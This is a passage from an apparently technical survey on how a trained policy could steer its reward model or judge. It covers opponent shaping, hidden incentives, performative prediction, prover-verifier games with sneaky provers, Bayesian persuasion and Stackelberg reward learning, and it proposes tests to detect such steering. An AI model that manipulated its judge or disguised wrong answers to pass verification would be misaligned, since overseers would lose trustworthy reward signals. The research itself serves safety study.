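The result against LOLA is less solid than it looks in the table. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisers and reported the better one for each pairing. M-FOS scored −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09 when trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best of a large population. With PPO, M-FOS scored −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02 and so gained no advantage, although both optimisers found a strategy that exploited the naive learner. Foerster and colleagues had guessed that a global search might exploit LOLA where gradient methods failed.

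M-FOS also worked in a larger game, the Coin Game, without access to the opponent's parameters. Two players move on a 3×3 grid and get a point for any coin they pick up, but when one player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points. Two ordinary PPO learners averaged 4.25 points each. When M-FOS played against a PPO learner, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the PPO learner scored −24.62. LOLA needs the opponent's parameters or an estimate of them, and Foerster and colleagues found that estimating them in the Coin Game reduced the share of collected coins that matched the player's own colour from about 80% to about 60%. A language-model policy normally has no access to its reward model's parameters either, so the M-FOS result suggests that hiding them is a weak defence against manipulation.

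Researchers have since applied opponent shaping to language models. *ShapeLLM*, the method in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), groups repeated matrix games into trials. The opponent updates after every episode, and the shaper updates only after the whole trial, so the shaper's training reward includes the later effects of its moves on the opponent. Its only information about those effects is a running summary, in its prompt, of what both players did. The opponent is another language-model agent rather than a learned judge, so this too is an analogy. But a policy would be in the same position as the shaper if its reward covered several rounds of reward-model retraining and its prompt contained some record of them.

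Another approach avoids the outer loop. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a formula that Duque and colleagues published in 2025, which changes only the advantage, the usual measure of how much better an action is than the agent's average. To agent $i$'s own advantage $A^i$ it adds

$$\beta\gamma \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^i_k\Big) A^j_t,$$

where $\gamma$ discounts over time, $\beta$ sets the strength, and $A^j_t$ is the other agent's advantage from the same joint action. If past moves went well for agent $i$, it favours actions that also benefit agent $j$, and if they went badly it favours actions that hurt agent $j$. The formula fits into PPO and needs no second derivatives, which removes most of the computing cost that has kept steering terms small in practice.

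Yang and colleagues observed something that looks like manipulation in their fencing robots. Two of the best attackers, trained as leaders, lured the defender into arm positions that limited its movement. This tactic works within a single bout rather than through the defender's training, so it resembles a policy steering its judge less than the games above do.

### Hidden incentives under myopic updates

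All the learners so far had an explicit reason to look ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a learner with a myopic update can still end up steering its future data. One example is a news recommender that becomes more accurate by driving away the users it predicts badly. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning algorithm does not respond to it. Their experiments use users or a simple environment in place of a learned judge.

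In one of the two tests, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its current payoff by 0.5 and raises its next one by 1, so constant cooperation earns 0.5 more per step than constant defection. The agent optimises only the current step, so it should defect. The two-round game has the same structure, since a careful answer lowers the payoff by 1 in the first round and raises it by 1.5 in the second.

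The other test is a prediction problem with two targets that average zero. The best predictions are 0 and 0, but predicting above 0.5 for the second target removes the random variation in the first target at the next step, which lowers future error.

Plain gradient training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, parameters included. The individual updates were as myopic as before, but with large populations the agents often cooperated with their future selves. A learner that happened to cooperate had better rewards when the outer loop compared the learners, so the loop copied it.

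Population-based training also failed when it compared learners after every step, so a longer horizon was not the only cause. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated just before too, so cooperation is correlated with high rewards even though it lowers the current reward. Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards failed the same way in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

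The simulated news recommender showed a similar pattern. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster, changed users' interests more, and changed the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%.

Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping, which rotates learners through several copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits another. In the simple tests, this brought cooperation close to the baseline, except in some small populations, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in the news recommender.

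For reward models, this makes the myopic update a weaker safeguard than it seems. Developers often train several policies with different settings and keep the best. If each policy trains for several rounds with its own reward model, and developers choose by that model's final score, they select for policies whose earlier answers made the model lenient. This effect appears to be untested in published work, but it does not require a gradient through the judge. Comparing the candidates with fresh human ratings, or with a single judge trained on none of their answers, would remove the advantage.

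### Stable under retraining, or steering it

It would help to be able to tell a policy that has merely settled down with its retrained judge from one that is steering it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the vocabulary. They study predictions that change what they predict, as when a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely. If a model with parameters $\theta$ leads to data $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it causes:

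$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z; \theta).$$

It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss once its effect on the data counts as well:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z; \theta).$$

Retraining the stable model on its current data would not change it, whereas the optimal model is chosen to account for how the data shift in response to it. Perdomo and colleagues point out that when people respond strategically to a classifier, the optimal model is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the classifier as leader. This is analogous to a policy and its judge, with the policy in the classifier's place and the judge in the population's. In the one-round careful-or-showy game, the stable policy is showy and the optimal one is careful.

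Their example of a biased coin shows how the optimal model gains. A feature $x$ is 1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The model predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta x$ and minimises squared error. The stable choice is $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the optimal choice is $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

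With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and $x = 1$, the stable model predicts 75% heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the coin then lands heads 77% of the time. The optimal model's prediction is less accurate, but its loss is lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model and the optimal models lie close to it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to any online algorithm with sublinear regret, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Without such conditions, according to *Dissecting Performative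 Prediction* (2026), neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

A predictor can be accurate and still steer the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape their data and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. Similarly, the policy could have steered a judge even if the judge's scores match the labels on its training answers.

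Two experiments would detect some of the steering. Developers could freeze a copy of the judge and keep training the policy against it. A stable policy would not change, while the careful policy from the one-round game would switch to showy answers. Developers could also refit a copy of the judge on the policy's newest answers and rescore them. In the two-round game, the score of the foresighted policy's second batch would drop from 2 to 0.5.

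The theory covers only part of the problem because it assumes that the same model always leads to the same data. A judge's state also depends on what the policy did in earlier rounds. The highest-reward plans in this section, such as being careful first and showy later or alternating endlessly, exist only because of that dependence.

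## Which player should move first

In the two-round careful-or-showy game, the policy gained by anticipating how the judge would learn. If the judge moves first, the policy loses that opportunity, because the judge commits to a way of scoring and the policy responds to it. Theory about provers and verifiers favours having the judge lead, while the actor-critic experiments favoured having the policy lead.

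### Provers and verifiers

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game about yes-or-no questions. The policy, called the prover, sees a problem and sends a message about it. The judge, called the verifier, sees the problem and the message and outputs a probability that the answer is yes. The verifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", regardless of the correct answer. Their interests therefore agree when the answer is yes and conflict when it is no. The verifier is too weak to solve the problems alone, but it can check a proof.

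The goal is a protocol that is complete, meaning some prover can convince the verifier of every true "yes", and sound, meaning no prover can convince the verifier of a false one.

Each player chooses a strategy (the parameters of its network), and the problem arrives. These three events can happen in eight orders, including two in which the players choose simultaneously. In the table, "necessary" means that every sound and complete protocol is an equilibrium, and "sufficient" means that every equilibrium is a sound and complete protocol.

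| Order of events | Necessary | Sufficient | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | yes | yes | nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | yes | yes | nothing |
| Both players at once, problem | yes | no | the players may fail to coordinate |
| Prover, verifier, problem | no | no | the prover hides information |
| Prover, problem, verifier | no | no | the verifier ignores the prover |
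| Problem, both players at once | no | no | the verifier ignores the prover |
| Problem, verifier, prover | no | no | the verifier ignores the prover |
| Problem, prover, verifier | no | no | the verifier ignores the prover |

In the last four orders, the verifier chooses its strategy after the problem is fixed. Either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is then a perfect strategy for that problem, so the verifier doesn't learn a way of checking that would work on other problems.

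If both players choose their strategies before seeing the problem, a sound and complete protocol is an equilibrium. So is a useless protocol in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it, because neither player can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone.

When the verifier leads, it can rule out the useless outcome. A sound and complete verifier has zero loss once the prover responds, because the prover sends valid proofs of true claims and no message can make the verifier accept a false one. Any other verifier has a positive loss, because it rejects a true claim or the prover finds a message that makes it accept a false one. The verifier therefore picks a sound and complete protocol if one is available.

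*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that this result fails without the restrictions that Anil and colleagues put on the two players, such as requiring the prover to be deterministic. For some problems that have a valid protocol, being a verifier-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid. This is probably partly because a valid protocol must limit the error on every problem, while a verifier that minimises its average loss can still be wrong about a rare one. The paper also proposes protocols with many rounds of messages, which in theory let a verifier check much harder problems than a single message does.

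### Why a leading prover says nothing

The failure of the prover-first order follows from the shape of the logarithm. Let a share $p$ of the problems have the answer yes, and let the verifier see only the prover's message $z$. Under the log loss, the verifier's best response to a message is to output $q(z)$, the true share of yes-problems among those that produce this message. Averaged over all messages, these shares must give back $p$:

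$$\mathbb{E}[q(z)] = p.$$

The function $-\log$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the prover's loss satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(z)] \ge -\log \mathbb{E}[q(z)] = -\log p.$$

The two sides are equal only if $q(z)$ is the same for every message, meaning the messages contain no information about the answer. A leading prover therefore does best by telling the verifier nothing about the answer. If the verifier can also learn something from the problem itself, the same argument applies within each group of problems that it cannot tell apart.

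With equal numbers of yes- and no-problems, the prover's average loss is 1 bit if it stays silent. If its messages leave the verifier 90% sure that the claim is true half of the time and 10% sure the other half, its average loss is 1.74 bits. If it proves every true claim, its loss is infinite, because the verifier then knows that every claim without a proof is false.

The steering term causes this silence. Anil and colleagues analyse a small game in which the prover has a proof for every true claim and can either show it or send a blank message. Suppose half of the claims are true, and the prover shows its proof for half of those. The verifier's best response is to assign probability 1 to claims with a proof and 1/3 to claims with a blank message. With the verifier frozen, showing proofs more often lowers the prover's loss, with a slope of −0.55. But fewer of the blanks then come from true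 claims, so retraining the verifier lowers the score of every blank, which adds a steering term of +1.00. The total slope is +0.45, so a prover that anticipates the retraining shows fewer proofs.

Anil and colleagues prove that a leading prover that follows this gradient ends up sending only blanks. If both players instead take ordinary gradient steps, so that the prover is myopic, and the verifier learns faster, the prover ends up giving a proof for every true claim and the verifier accepts only proofs.

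"Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games" used ordinary alternating updates in its larger experiments because the leader's gradient takes too much computation. Every verifier-leading equilibrium in its setting is also a Nash equilibrium, so it looked for a Nash equilibrium and then tested whether the verifier could withstand a stronger prover. In one task, a 10×10 image contains a red or a blue plus sign, the prover always argues for blue, and the verifier sees only the parts of the image that the message points to. The prover learned to send the location of a blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the most convincing patch.

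They then froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover, then optimised the messages directly. The verifier still rejected nearly every false claim, whereas one trained with a prover that always cooperated rejected none. These results come from the best checkpoint and the best of four runs, so a typical run may be less robust.

### The prosecutor and the pass mark

A leader that moves before a perfectly rational judge can still gain from controlling the evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a court. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the court convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor, who wants convictions, chooses what investigation to run and must report the result honestly. The court knows the design of the investigation.

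Without an investigation, the court acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, it convicts 30% of defendants. The best design for the prosecutor reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. This labels 60% of defendants guilty, half of whom are guilty. The court is exactly 50% sure of guilt in each of these cases and convicts them all.

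The court reasons correctly, and its average belief in guilt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the investigation. No investigation the prosecutor designs can change that average. The prosecutor can only choose how the court's beliefs are spread around it, and whether spreading them helps depends on how the payoff varies with belief. The table gives the average payoff for four payoff functions, where $\mu$ is the court's belief that the defendant is guilty.

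| Payoff at belief $\mu$ | No investigation | The prosecutor's design | Full truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log \mu$ | −1.20 | −∞ | −∞ |
| $\mu$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 if $\mu \ge 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| $\mu^2$ | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the leader should reveal nothing if its payoff is concave in the belief, like the prover's $\log \mu$, and everything if it is convex. If the payoff is linear, how much the leader reveals makes no difference to its expected payoff. With a pass mark, the leader does best by mixing cases so that as many as possible end up just above the mark.

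A fully retrained judge with accurate labels is in the same position as the court, because it learns how often each kind of output deserves its label. A policy rewarded with the judge's average belief gains nothing by making bad outputs harder to tell from good ones. An accept-or-reject rule on the same scores creates a threshold, which gives the policy a reason to produce bad outputs that look just like good ones. The raw score of a reward model trained on comparisons is usually a log-odds, $\log(\mu/(1-\mu))$, which is concave when $\mu$ is below one half and convex when it is above, so the policy's incentive to disguise bad outputs depends on how good its outputs already are.

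In this example, the court would also gain from moving first. After the prosecutor's investigation, the court is right in 70% of cases, the same as if it acquitted everyone. If it could commit in advance to convict only at 90% certainty, the prosecutor's best investigation would lead it to convict a third of the defendants, nine in ten of them guilty, and the court would be right in about 97% of cases. The commitment has to be binding because it requires the court to acquit a defendant who is probably guilty if the certainty is below 90%. Developers who refit the judge after every change in the policy do not make such a commitment.

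### Helpful and sneaky language models

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the game from yes-or-no questions to grade-school maths problems, for which the prover writes a whole solution. One language model plays both a helpful and a sneaky prover, and its prompt tells it which to be. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier, a smaller language model, rates highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that it rates highly. In each round, a fresh verifier trains first, on solutions from the starting model and all earlier provers, half of them correct. The verifier is then frozen, and a fresh prover trains against it.

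Kirchner and colleagues prove a version of the verifier-first theorem for this game, but their training does not compute how the provers would react to a change in the verifier. The verifier fits past provers, so it leads only in the sense that each new prover optimises against a fixed verifier. The sneaky prover partly compensates for this, because it is rewarded for producing the kind of examples that would correct the verifier, which the foresighted policy in the two-round game gained by withholding.

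A baseline prover trained only for correct answers reached the highest accuracy, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution were slower and less accurate on them than on the starting model's solutions. After several rounds of the game, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the starting model, though less accurate than the baseline, and its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's. This evaluation used nearly 16,000 judgments from 75 contractors, so the improvement for human readers is reasonably well supported, at least on easy maths.

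The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. Its errors became subtler over the rounds, and contractors caught fewer of them, but this finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

Their verifiers did become harder to fool. They trained new sneaky provers from scratch against each round's verifier, and these provers needed more and more training to succeed. Verifier size, measured by pretraining computation, mattered. Training was unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds when it was as large as the prover. The solutions were hard to read in both cases.

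Two other reward schemes did less well. One rewarded a prover for the verifier's score only if its solution was correct (or incorrect, for the sneaky prover). The two provers soon wrote in recognisably different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to judge solutions by style instead of checking the maths. The other scheme used a single prover with no assigned role, rewarded it only for the verifier's score, and retrained the verifier each round, much as in iterative RLHF. Later verifiers resisted exploitation for longer, but the flawed pilot showed no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions.

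Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, say that legibility lowered accuracy in that experiment from 80% to 60%. They avoid the loss by splitting the prover in two. They train a solver only to give correct answers and a translator to rewrite each solution so that the verifier can check it. The translator is also rewarded for keeping the solver's answer. On a similar set of maths problems, the solver scored 57.0% alone and 56.9% with its translator, while their version of the ordinary game scored 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they note that their ordinary prover may have scored lower because it could not reason before writing its proof.

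*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) extends the helpful and sneaky roles to another task, in which one model searches for evidence and another answers from it. However, it adds noise to the evidence instead of training a sneaky searcher.

Other work leaves the verifier frozen. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a frozen language model does not guarantee a sound or complete protocol, since near the limit of its knowledge it may reject good arguments and miss flawed ones. In a test described in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a larger model knew the correct answers to difficult science questions but defended wrong ones to a smaller model. The smaller model accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, and 9.1% when the larger model was told that its opponent was weaker and that it should keep up a convincing defence. Neither model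 had been trained for this game, so a prover optimised against the verifier could get many more wrong answers accepted.

### Reward models that lead

In RLHF, a judge that moves first would choose its scores by anticipating the policy they will produce. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) sets up the problem this way. The follower is a policy trained to completion on the current reward model, and the leader's gradient includes how that policy changes with the reward model. This gradient is the total derivative with the players swapped, so it requires the inverse Hessian of the policy's objective. On simulated robot tasks, the paper's algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods.

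In the RLHF version by Chakraborty and colleagues, the leader's objective is how well the reward model predicts people's choices between two of the policy's attempts. Taken literally, this means a leading reward model could raise its accuracy by inducing an erratic policy. If a policy always does well, people choose between two equally good attempts almost at random, and no reward model can predict their choices, whereas the choices are easy to predict if the policy sometimes fails badly. The reported gains suggest that this incentive did not dominate in the experiments.

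In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the leader a more direct goal, the user's benefit from the final answers. The follower is a language model trained with the usual KL penalty for departing from a base model. Its best response has a known formula, so the leader needs no Hessian. The leader can do better by exaggerating the difference in value between answers. Suppose the base model gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%, and the user values them at 1 and 2. If the reward model assigns these values and the penalty has a weight of 1, the share of neutral answers rises only to 23%, for an average value to the user of 1.23. If it assigns 0 and 3 instead, the share rises to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

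With only two answers, this is the same as cutting the penalty to a third. With many answers and prompts, weakening the penalty cannot reproduce the effect of the best reward model. Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and $B$, the leader should give $B$ to every answer above a pass mark and 0 to every answer below it. The pass mark for each prompt is the average value that the resulting policy delivers, which is 1.69 in the example with $B = 3$. They estimate it by sampling answers from the base model. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the method won or tied more than 66% of comparisons with each baseline on average.

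The theory assumes that the leader knows what users value. If the leader learned those values from data, a pass mark would give the maximum reward to any answer that the leader overrates enough to clear the mark. By the argument about the prosecutor, the pass mark would also reward a policy for answers that barely pass. The cap on rewards limits how far the policy can move towards such answers, but it does not correct the leader's errors.

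### Other pairs of players

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models*, have the policy move first against an imaginary adversary that alters the preference data, rather than against a judge with labels. The adversary picks the shift in the data that hurts the policy most, up to a distance $\varepsilon$. The game is zero-sum, so the policy has no incentive to manipulate its opponent. They prove that the policy's regret (how far it falls short of the best policy for the altered data) is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$.

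They used this to train language models from 2,000 human comparisons, a thirtieth of the usual dataset. The policy ranked its own answers to create more comparisons, and the adversary reweighted them. After three rounds, a model with 8 billion parameters won 40.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 on a standard test, or 33.3% after a correction for answer length. The bound covers errors in the policy's labels only if the errors are small, and a policy that consistently ranks its own bad habits highly could make large ones.

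*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* has two language models answer in turn, which helps when preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no answer is best, and two players who choose at the same time have to randomise. If one player answers first and the other sees that answer, the leader should pick A, because A still gets 40% of the votes against its strongest reply, C, which is more than B or C would get against theirs. In the experiments, the follower's answers beat those of ordinary RLHF, and the follower could also improve answers written by other models.

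### Why actors lead well and provers do not

The actor-critic experiments of Zheng and colleagues and the theory of Anil and colleagues support opposite choices of leader, but they concern different games. An actor can change its labels, because better behaviour earns higher returns. When the critic has an offset and refits on the actor's latest behaviour, its errors average to zero, so a leading actor can raise its average score only by earning higher returns. A prover cannot change whether a claim is true, so its average label stays at $p$ and it can influence only how well the verifier tells true claims from false ones. Under the log loss, the prover does better when the verifier cannot tell them apart.

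The judges also differ, because a verifier's loss measures wrong answers, which are what the developers care about, while a critic's loss measures only how badly it predicts the returns that the actor collects. A leading critic could therefore reduce its loss by steering the actor towards predictable behaviour. Suppose one action always earns 1 and another earns 0 or 4 with equal probability. The second is better on average, but even the best estimate of its return has a mean squared error of 4. A leading critic would rate the first action higher, the actor would choose it, and the critic's loss would be zero. Underrating the second action doesn't increase the critic's loss if the critic trains only on the actions the actor takes. Leading critics have this problem in addition to the flat objective that Zheng and colleagues blame for their poor results.

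One way to choose a leader is to substitute the follower's best response into the leader's objective and check whether the result is what the developers want. If a GAN's generator leads, the resulting objective is a distance between the generated and real data. If an actor leads and the critic is suitable, the objective is the true return. If a verifier leads, the objective is its error rate against the most persuasive prover, but if the prover leads, it can minimise the resulting objective by saying nothing.

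A language model that answers open questions can earn a better label by solving the problem, like an actor, or by making a wrong answer harder to recognise, like a prover. Letting the policy lead suits problem solving if the judge refits on fresh and accurate labels, while letting the judge lead guards against deceptive answers. No published experiment seems to have trained the same language model and judge in both orders. The actor-critic results come from programs that approximated the leader's gradient, whereas the case for a leading verifier rests on theorems about exact equilibria. Experiments with provers have used alternating training, in which neither player anticipates the other.
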